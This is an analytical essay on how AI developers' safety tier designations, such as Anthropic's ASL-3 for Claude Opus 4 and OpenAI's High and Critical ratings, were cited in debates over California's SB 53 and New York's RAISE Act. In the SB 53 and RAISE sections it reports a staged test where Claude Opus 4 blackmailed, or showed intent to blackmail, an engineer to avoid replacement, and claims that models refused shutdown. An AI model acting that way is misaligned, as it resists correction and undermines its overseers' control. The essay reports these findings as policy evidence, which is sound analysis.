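# AI developers' safety tier designations as evidence of AGI urgency in legislative debates

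## What a safety tier designation says and how it becomes a political argument

A safety tier is a level in an AI developer's own policy that pairs a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, with safeguards the developer has promised to apply. Anthropic, which makes Claude, numbers its tiers as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. A designation is a developer's announcement that one of its models has reached, or may have reached, a tier.

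Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. Since then, legislators, advocates and officials have cited safety tier designations as a reason to regulate AI quickly, and sometimes as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI means AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The designations are narrow and mostly hedged, so the political argument depends heavily on what a speaker adds to them.

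### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Under a safety tier system, a developer sets a capability threshold, tests new models against it, decides internally which tier applies, and puts that tier's safeguards in place. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, covers all four steps.

The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the point at which a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education, such as an undergraduate degree, to get, make or use such weapons. The criterion is uplift, the extra help a model gives compared with other tools, such as a search engine. A model that recites the formula for sarin gives almost no uplift, because anyone can look the formula up. Anthropic was worried about long projects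 with many steps, in which a novice repeatedly comes back for help when something goes wrong.

Anthropic could not test for this by asking novices to build a weapon, so it used proxy tasks. On some of these, Claude Opus 4 clearly beat its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some outside red-teamers (people who try to misuse a model to find its weaknesses) told the company that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic also ran uplift trials, in which biosecurity experts graded how much the model, without its new safeguards, could improve a novice's attempt at a bioweapon. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, by Perrigo in TIME, reported that the model did significantly better in those trials than Google search or earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, a sibling model, improved more modestly and remained far below the threshold.

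Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the tiers, requires the higher tier when a model reaches a threshold. As Anthropic explained in its announcement, the policy also requires the higher tier when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had established this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for Claude Opus 4 it wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was applying the tier as a precaution while it continued testing. If the model turned out to be below the threshold, the company might go back to ASL-2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

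This designation is precautionary, meaning that the developer could not rule out a capability, not that it found the model has it. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were needed, because it wanted to be ready early and to start learning from practice. The date of the designation therefore reflects this earlier decision as well as a measurement of the model.

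To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous material, at first only material about biological weapons. It also added monitoring and offered rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably defeat the protections. To prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it set up more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. These controls are meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic still judged itself vulnerable to governments.

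Strictly speaking, ASL-3 refers to a set of protections. People who talk of "an ASL-3 model" are using it as a rating of the model, and the difference matters when the company has applied the protections without deciding whether the model needs them.

### Designations by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its first High designation in biology two months later, for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The designation applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report OpenAI published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" of such a capability and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

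The test results were mixed enough to explain the hesitation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard biology questions that reward a thorough literature search. ChatGPT agent answered four of them, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On a set of 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that does not refuse requests. They expected it to greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to High and that, although each step since had been small, enough small steps would eventually bring a model to that level. The company rated the same product below High in cybersecurity.

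Google's nearest equivalent is the critical capability level. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, sets an alert threshold short of each level to give warning before a model reaches it. *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift, that more study was needed to determine whether it had reached the level itself, and that Google had added safeguards in the meantime. Almost a year later, in an interview about biological risk for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google had still not reached a critical capability level. A speaker who lists Google beside Anthropic and OpenAI as having "crossed the line" in biology is therefore overstating what Google announced in 2025.

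OpenAI's assessment of Astra began as a precaution and became a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, which roughly means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

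| Date | Developer | Model | Tier | Domain | Precautionary or a finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | CBRN weapons | Precautionary |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High | Biology and chemistry | Precautionary |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold, short of a critical capability level | CBRN weapons | Alert reached; safeguards precautionary |
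| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Possibly Critical | Cybersecurity | Precautionary |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Critical | Cybersecurity | Finding |

By August 2026, a High designation had become routine. That month OpenAI updated ChatGPT for everyone, including free users, with models it treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The designation had been news in July 2025, so a citation of "High" means little without the date and the domain.

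### From a designation to a call for law

The political argument usually begins when a company assigns a model to a safety tier. A speaker then cites the designation as an admission by the people who know the technology best, and concludes that legislation is needed soon.

The middle step makes the argument persuasive. Courts have long given extra weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it, and a designation looks like one. Claude was earning Anthropic more than $2 billion a year in annualised revenue when the company announced that the model might help terrorists. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not want to affect its customers. A firm that accepts these drawbacks presumably believes what it is announcing, though critics reply that warnings can also serve a company's interests. An admission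 is also evidence only of what it states, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI stated that they were uncertain.

A simpler argument for turning a designation into law is that the tiers are voluntary, and it depends much less on how dangerous the model is. As Perrigo pointed out, a company can change its policy or drop it, judges its own compliance, and risks little beyond its reputation if it breaks its word. Someone who thinks the safeguards around Claude Opus 4 were sensible can ask why they should depend on a company's promise. That argument supports a legal duty to keep and publish such policies, but gives much less support to a deadline.

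Speakers who cite a safety tier designation as evidence of urgency infer one of three claims from it. The danger claim is that the model could now help cause serious harm. The speed claim is that capabilities are advancing faster than lawmaking. The AGI claim is that AGI, or AI of comparable power, is near. A designation alone doesn't establish any of these claims, and each requires a different additional premise.

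**The danger claim** assumes that the capability can reach someone who would use it. Developers run these tests on models without safeguards, but the public gets the model with safeguards in place. Anyone who asserts a present danger has to believe that the safeguards will sometimes fail, that someone will steal the weights, or that another developer will release an equally capable model with weaker protection. All three are plausible. By the launch, Anthropic's reward scheme had already turned up one universal jailbreak, which the company fixed. But Google DeepMind noted that a real attack also takes restricted materials and specialised skill, and often fails anyway. A careful speaker can argue that a small chance of a pandemic is enough to justify a law. Kaplan made a similar case for caution when he contrasted attacks that kill ten or a hundred people with the millions who died of COVID.

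**The speed claim** needs at least two designations based on comparable tests, and an estimate of how long a bill takes to become an enforceable law. Anthropic placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet safely below the CBRN threshold in February 2025 but could not do the same for Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI's cybersecurity record is stronger evidence, since the company rated ChatGPT agent below High in July 2025 and Astra as Critical less than fourteen months later. Changes to the tests weaken such comparisons. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with one on which models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower, and had to run two older models again to keep a basis for comparison. Thresholds can also make gradual change look sudden, because a model just above the line makes the news even though it may differ very little from one just below it.

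**The AGI claim** assumes that skill in one dangerous domain is a good sign of skill in nearly all others. Of the three premises, this is the hardest to support with a designation, because developers grade each domain separately and the grades differ. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology but rated it below High in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at the alert threshold for CBRN but reported in the same document that the model had not reached the company's levels for machine learning research. A system that knows a lot of virology and can search the literature might give a novice real uplift and still be far from AGI.

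Some tiers do bear on AGI. According to Perrigo, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, around the time models could pose a major threat to national security or carry out AI research without human input. People who expect AGI soon tend to watch closely for automated AI research. But Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not require ASL-4, so the May 2025 announcement that speakers cite as evidence of urgency came with a statement from the same company that, if anything, counts against the AGI claim.

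In a speech the three claims run together easily. Here is an invented sentence of the kind a senator might deliver:

> "The company that built this machine admits it can help a terrorist make a plague, which last year's machine could not do. If we wait for next year's, we will be writing laws for something that outthinks us all."

The danger claim is in the opening words, where "can" has replaced "we cannot rule out that it can". The speed claim in the middle has the same flaw, because if the new model's ability is unproven, so is the gap between the two models. The AGI claim at the end has no support. But "the company admits" seems to apply to the whole sentence, so a listener may attribute to the company a forecast that it never made.

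Press coverage can turn "might" into "can" before a politician repeats the claim. The day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification meant the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. This fairly paraphrases OpenAI's definition of High but misstates the company's conclusion, since OpenAI had only decided to treat the model as if it met that definition. A legislator's aide who read the article but not the system card would have dropped the hedge without meaning to exaggerate.

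The senator could have argued for a law without making any claim about AGI, using only facts that were accurate in May 2025. The company could not rule out that this model would help a novice build such a weapon, though it had been able to rule that out for the previous model, and no act of Congress required it to tell the public about the next one.

### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers had a reason to want something like a safety tier designation before any existed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report's 96 experts, who were advised by a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. In the report, published in January 2025, they wrote that AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have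 to decide without much scientific evidence. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capability it may be too late to act.

Bengio and the other experts thought that early warning systems might ease the dilemma, including company frameworks that trigger set safeguards when new evidence of risk appears. A safety tier is one such system, and a designation is its warning. Designations appeal to legislators because they arrive before anyone has been hurt and come from people who have tested the model in ways outsiders cannot. But this also makes them hard for legislators to check. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both withheld the details of the attacks they had in mind, for fear of helping attackers, and Bengio noted that much of the relevant research on biological and chemical risk is classified.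 A legislator who relies on a designation in this field is therefore largely taking the company's word.

A precautionary designation also doesn't resolve the dilemma of whether to act early on thin evidence. Anthropic faced its own version in May 2025 and chose to act early. This carried fairly little burden because the company had reserved the right to remove the protections later. Legislatures seldom repeal a statute so easily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) restated the dilemma a year later and described the risk of acting early as entrenching measures that do not work. So a speaker who argues that "the company took precautions, and so should we" also has to show that the proposed law would impose little burden if the fear proved unfounded, or that it would be easy to amend.

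Some laws pass that test more easily than others. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that demanding strong evidence before regulation served to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They wanted governments to start with regulations that produce evidence, by helping people identify and study the risks, rather than simply act on weaker evidence. A law that makes developers publish their tests and report what they find fits a precautionary designation well, since it would be useful whether or not the worry proved justified. A ban or a licensing scheme would need evidence closer to a finding.

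The January 2025 report's evidence on biological risk included a major AI company's decision to raise its own rating of its best model from "low" to "medium". Four months later, Anthropic cited the same report in its account of ASL-3 to support the point that AI lowers some barriers to chemical and biological weapons. The report also included other evidence, such as experiments, so the overlap is only partial. But a speaker who presents an international scientific assessment and a company's designation as independent sources is counting some of the same evidence twice.

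*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) brought the dilemma to California lawmakers in June, a month after Anthropic made the first designation by activating ASL-3. It quoted the passage from the international report and based its account of the state of AI on that assessment.

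## California's SB 53: company warnings as the evidence a governor had asked for

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the means to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. John Bennett reprinted much of the veto message in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), his briefing on the successor bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

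Newsom also complained that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A new bill would therefore need evidence of where capabilities were heading and, ideally, a better way than cost to identify dangerous models. Safety tiers looked useful for both, because they are defined by capability and developers' designations are dated.

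After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group. Their assignment, which repeated the language of the veto, was to develop "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and their risks, as quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office in *What They Are Saying*. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, so it would have been hard to dismiss the group as a panel of Wiener's allies.

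### What the working group added between March and June

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, two months before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. CalMatters described the draft as a push for more transparency about how companies build and run their models. SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) led with the group's advice that lawmakers anticipate risks nobody had yet thought of.

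Wiener responded to the draft by urging policymakers to act quickly because of the pace of AI, according to MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025). No developer had made a designation yet. The new bill, SB 53, had started in February as largely a whistleblower measure. Ten days after the draft came out, Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025) reported that Wiener wanted to shape the bill around the group's work. Most of the company evidence came after Wiener had decided to follow the group, and it strengthened the argument for doing so.

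The group received more than 60 comments on the draft, and some commenters pointed out that its account of capabilities and risks was out of date. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June, included several new paragraphs of evidence in the introduction. The report said evidence had grown "even since the release of the draft" that models could help novices with CBRN weapons and that people could lose control of AI systems. It added that the companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

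It supported this with statements from three companies. In late February, OpenAI had reported Medium risk, then the rating just below High, for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. The same month, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, and thought a revised version might within months reach the critical capability level, at which a model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less.

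The group considered the biological evidence especially strong. It cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and quoted OpenAI's April system card for o3 and o4-mini. According to the card, several biology evaluations indicated that the company's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That ability would put them over the High threshold, which OpenAI expected models to cross in the near future.

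The "on the cusp" sentence is a forecast about models that OpenAI had kept below High. It was also not entirely new in April, because OpenAI said it was repeating a statement from its earlier system card for deep research. Anthropic's decision in May is therefore the clearest sign of change after the March draft.

The group's one-sentence description of that decision was slightly wrong. After defining ASL-3, the group wrote that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Anthropic had written that it could not rule out that they *were* needed. The error does little harm, since readers can still tell that the designation was precautionary. But in the next paragraph, after the "on the cusp" quotation, the group wrote that Claude Opus 4 "has demonstrated similar CBRN-related capabilities", giving as examples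 helping users to access biological knowledge with both peaceful and military uses and to source nuclear-grade uranium. These examples came from Anthropic's system card, but a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had reached a firmer conclusion about the threshold than it had.

Newsom had asked for a trajectory, and the group included a section headed "Changes Since SB 1047 Veto in September 2024". The section consists mostly of dated company statements, each on the company's own scale and most made within about three months. The best pair comes from Anthropic, which said in February that its next model might need ASL-3 and in May that it could not rule out that it did. Elsewhere, the group called methods for evaluating AI "nascent and ad hoc" and noted that no common standard existed for measuring how much AI augments human abilities. ASL-3 and High both depend on that measurement.

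The group called the evidence on weapons and loss of control inconclusive, and reported that some experts thought such harms were decades away while others expected them within months. This amounts to a hedged danger claim and a speed claim over a short interval, but not an AGI claim. The group wrote that AGI "looms large as an uncertain variable", and experts disagreed about how to define it, whether anyone could build it, and when.

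### The Assembly committee's analysis of 16 July

Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July in line with the group's recommendations. The amended bill would require large developers to publish a safety protocol, and a transparency report with each new model. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill eight days later and had Bennett's analysis, which was more than 50 pages long.

In the analysis, Bennett wrote that the race to build AGI was on and that "the finish line may not be far away". In support, he cited o3's strong results on tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning, where it beat human experts in some cases. He also cited a 2024 forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which he summarised as AGI in perhaps "a few thousand days", and added that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it might come sooner. He sourced Amodei's view to a web page of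 predictions by technology executives and to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI advances very quickly. Bennett conceded that some experts doubted AGI was imminent or even attainable, citing a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz whose headline called AGI unlikely "anytime soon".

None of this is strong evidence. Beating experts on certain tests falls well short of the definition of AGI that Bennett quoted. Altman and Amodei know their models well, but their companies sell them. Even taken at face value, the phrase is loose, since three thousand days is more than eight years.

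The AGI passage contains no safety tier designations, and ASL-3 does not appear anywhere in the analysis. Bennett did cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, but for an experiment in which researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In the July analysis, Bennett wrote that the model then "blackmailed the engineer". By September, he had changed this to an indicated *intent* to blackmail. He presented the test as a sign that people could lose control of AI, but noted that the behaviour had appeared only in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk.

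The analysis is weakest on biological weapons, where ASL-3 would have been most useful. Bennett relied on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. For chemical weapons, he cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 candidate agents in six hours. Neither involved the models that companies were selling in mid-2025.

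The working group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning whether AI poses dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. Bennett answered that a search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can guide a user in making a previously unknown one. He cited no evidence, and his claim went further than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had announced. Anthropic's uplift trials, which included a comparison to Google search, had addressed roughly the right question. Describing those trials in a sentence that kept Anthropic's hedge would have made a better case than the one the committee read.

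### How Wiener and the sponsors used the report

Three advocacy organisations sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Their campaign drew heavily on the working group, which had summarised the *International AI Safety Report* and listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The Secure AI Project and its allies quoted the full phrase in a letter to the committee. Wiener's statement for the same hearing left out "unclear" and referred to "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm". The bill's legislative findings also kept "growing evidence" and omitted "unclear", though they added that the systems *could* pose catastrophic risks if developers were careless.

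Senator Scott Wiener's press release from the week after the legislature passed SB 53 came closer to citing designations. His office quoted the working group's passage about "concerning capability jumps" and inserted the names of OpenAI and Anthropic in brackets to make clear whose reporting it was. The release introduced the passage by stating that the most advanced AI companies and researchers "acknowledge" increasing risks of catastrophic damage. This is the familiar argument that treats companies' own admissions as evidence of the risk. But the quotation stopped just before the group's account of what each company had reported, so readers would have had to open the group's report to learn about ASL-3, High, or Anthropic's uncertainty.

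In the same release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the leaders of major AI companies agreed with researchers like him that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future. He complained that the law required less of these companies than of sandwich shops. Without making any claim about AGI, he and Wiener's office argued that the danger was growing and that a law would only hold companies to the voluntary commitments they had already made to deal with it.

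Anthropic's own letter in support is more surprising because it did not cite the company's ASL-3 designation. Bennett printed the letter in a second briefing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September. By then Anthropic had been running Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 for almost four months and could have told legislators why. Instead it described its Responsible Scaling Policy in general terms and wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

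### The opposition

None of the opponents whose letters Bennett printed disputed what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reported about their models. They mostly attacked the form of the law.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, came closest to challenging the evidence. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and complained that companies might face investigation over "assumptions about what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". A precautionary designation rests on such an assumption, so if the Chamber was right, a legislature should not act on grounds that had been enough for Anthropic. A legislature may reasonably need stronger grounds than a company, since the state can impose penalties. But SB 53 required developers to describe how they assessed the risk, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public, and it did not punish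 them for having a risky model.

The Chamber also objected to the burden of planning for every conceivable misuse and warned that published reports could help attackers or competitors. In its letter, it criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which came from SB 1047 and was not in the July text of SB 53. It asked instead for a threshold that took account of a model's capabilities, as the companies' tiers already did, and of how people use it.

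The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. They argued that SB 53, by applying only to "large developers", conflicted with both Newsom's veto message and the working group's advice. Newsom had warned that focusing on the largest models could create a false sense of security. The working group had cautioned against rules based on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with influential models. The coalition also wanted the definitions to follow the marginal risk standard, and compared detailed disclosure of security practices to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. But it conceded much about the pace of AI, calling it essential for safety laws to respond quickly to advances in capability, especially when models were nearing thresholds associated with catastrophic risk.

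The Silicon Valley Leadership Group registered its opposition at both hearings, but Bennett quoted no argument from it.

The sponsors answered most of these objections in their July letter. To the charge that the dangers were hypothetical, they replied in effect that SB 53 was partly meant to gather more evidence about them. They called the demands on large companies minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily, and said the reportable incidents were tightly defined. On size, they pointed out that the bill covered only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If smaller developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General would have to propose a remedy to the legislature.

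The last answer is the least satisfying. Large companies can spend the most on capability, and a law can be a real burden on small ones, but neither fact makes a small developer's model safe. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president had co-led the working group, found that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below the signed law's computing threshold. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that those models were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

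Some objections changed the bill. By September the legislature had exempted information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form without an AI model, which moved the definition of catastrophic risk closer to the marginal risk standard. It had also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Bennett listed the higher threshold among the concessions to opponents, though it made the law depend even more on company size.

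### How a voluntary tier became a legal disclosure

The July analysis cited tiers in one place, to justify an amendment. Bennett argued that the bill concentrated on how developers test models and reduce risks, which might not reveal enough about what the models could do. He cited Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's "on the cusp" sentence, both from the working group's report, and wrote that they showed companies using thresholds to decide when a model needs safeguards. If the companies had to publish their thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the companies' reports. Such checks are harder in biology because the companies are secretive about possible attacks.

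Bennett inferred from these statements that the thresholds were useful and that the public should be able to see them. He did not infer that a model was already dangerous, that lawmakers were falling behind, or that AGI was near. This was the most modest use of company warnings in the California debate, and the one with the clearest effect on the bill. In both of his examples, a company had reported that a model was approaching a tier but had not reached it. On 17 July, the day after the hearing, OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution, so its forecast came true at least to that extent.

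Wiener accepted the amendment. A developer would have to publish the thresholds it used, how it would tell whether a model had reached one, and what it would do then. Its transparency report would have to state whether the model had reached a threshold. The first time any model reached one, the developer would have to tell the Attorney General within 15 days, just as it would have to report a theft of the model's weights.

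Much of this was gone by September. The table compares the July amendments with the 5 September text, which the legislature passed and Newsom signed later that month.

| Subject | Committee amendments, July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Publish them, with the method of assessment and the planned response | Publish how the company defines and assesses them, and how it applies safeguards in response |
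| Results for each new model | State whether the model has reached a threshold, and any action taken | Summarise the risk assessments and their results |
| First model to reach a threshold | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which the threshold rules apply | $100 million | $500 million |

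Of the changes to the bill, dropping the incident report most affects the use of designations as warnings. Under the July text, California would have received official notice each time a company decided that a model had reached a new level of danger. Legislators could then have cited a state record as well as a company's blog post. Under the final text, they depend on what the company puts in its transparency report, which can be a system card.

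The July wording also had a weakness, because it applied only when a model had "attained" a threshold. In 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had found that any of its models had done so. Anthropic could have argued that Claude Opus 4 did not trigger the rule, because the company had only failed to rule the capability out. The September text works better for a precautionary designation, since it requires a summary of the assessment and its results, even if they are inconclusive.

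The final version also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Even the maximum fine is less than five hours' revenue for a company earning $2 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in May 2025.

Without the audit, the companies assess their own work. In July, Bennett had compared relying on a developer's self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't provide for outside checks of the companies' tests.

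The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *From Veto to Victory* (2025). From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, and it may recommend criteria that reflect what a model can do. In the meantime, each company chooses its own thresholds. A company can raise a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

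## New York's RAISE Act and the fight over federal preemption

On 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats. In the form that passed, the bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models. These companies would have to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose serious incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests showed posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

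The duty to hold back a model would have given a company's own assessment more legal weight than SB 53 does. A developer that placed a model in a dangerous tier would have given the state's Attorney General evidence against releasing it, so the sponsors had good reason to talk about designations. Over the next six months they repeatedly cited developers' warnings in their arguments, but neither named a tier in their four press releases, in Gounardes's speech on the Senate floor, or in Bores's article for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

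### The warnings the sponsors chose

On the day the bill passed, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He added that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices, and linked to the system card that California's working group quoted five days later. This claim about danger is careful because it distinguishes experts from novices and present abilities from expected ones. Gounardes also made a claim about speed, that AI was "evolving faster than any technology in human history", but gave no source.

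He was less careful in the chamber. According to the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), he told senators that the bill would help keep AI from creating chemical and biological weapons, "which this technology right now is fully capable of". No developer had announced such a capability, and ASL-3 was only a precaution. The claim had changed from "might" to "can" within a day, without a journalist rewording it.

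Gounardes did mention Anthropic in the speech, but for an op-ed in the *New York Times*. He paraphrased the company's chief executive as asking government to require safety plans, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described the op-ed as criticizing a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 without debate, and Gounardes spoke only to explain his vote. Assembly members questioned Bores. When Michael Novakhov asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent, Bores named bioterrorism, then added that AI models sometimes refused to shut down and had blackmailed developers. The blackmail example apparently came from Anthropic's staged test of Claude Opus 4, which Bennett also used in his analysis for California's Assembly.

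On 31 July, the RAISE Act's sponsors responded in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025) to a warning from Sam Altman that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". Altman had complained that he kept trying to "flash the warning lights" but that "the world is not taking us seriously". The sponsors answered that they took the threats very seriously and had written the bill for that reason.

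The sponsors' statement began, "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." In the remarks they quoted, Altman described a growing capability and a world that was not listening, but he did not call for regulation. The sponsors took his claim about danger and added the call for regulation themselves.

Exactly two weeks earlier, OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent High in biology. The sponsors did not mention the designation, though it would have given them more evidence than a remark did, since it came with a definition and test results. It also followed OpenAI's April forecast, which Gounardes had quoted in June. Two assessments of the same danger by the same company, three months apart, were probably the best support available that summer for a claim that AI was advancing quickly. An opponent could have pointed out that the designation was precautionary.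 Altman's remark, as the sponsors quoted it, had no such hedge, which may be why it suited a press release better.

In August the sponsors also used the companies' conduct to argue that rules like New York's were workable. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, argued that this showed the claim that leading developers could not comply with such rules was a lie. The signatures are evidence that the rules are workable, but not of how dangerous the models are or how fast they are improving. The sponsors relied on "experts, international bodies, and the literal godfathers of AI" for evidence of the danger.

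All four releases quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and attributed these risks to "near-future" systems. From July onward, the releases also referred to a "growing consensus among experts" that the "policy window" might close soon. The support for this was a sentence in the working group's report saying that the opportunity to establish effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely". This is much weaker than saying the window might close soon, and a single report doesn't show a consensus among experts.

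Bores explained the idea better in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*. He said that if governments wait too long, companies' practices may become too ingrained for laws to change easily. He compared this to social media, where legislators were trying to add policies 10 to 20 years late. His claim about speed concerns habits and institutions, and it would hold even if no model had come near a safety tier.

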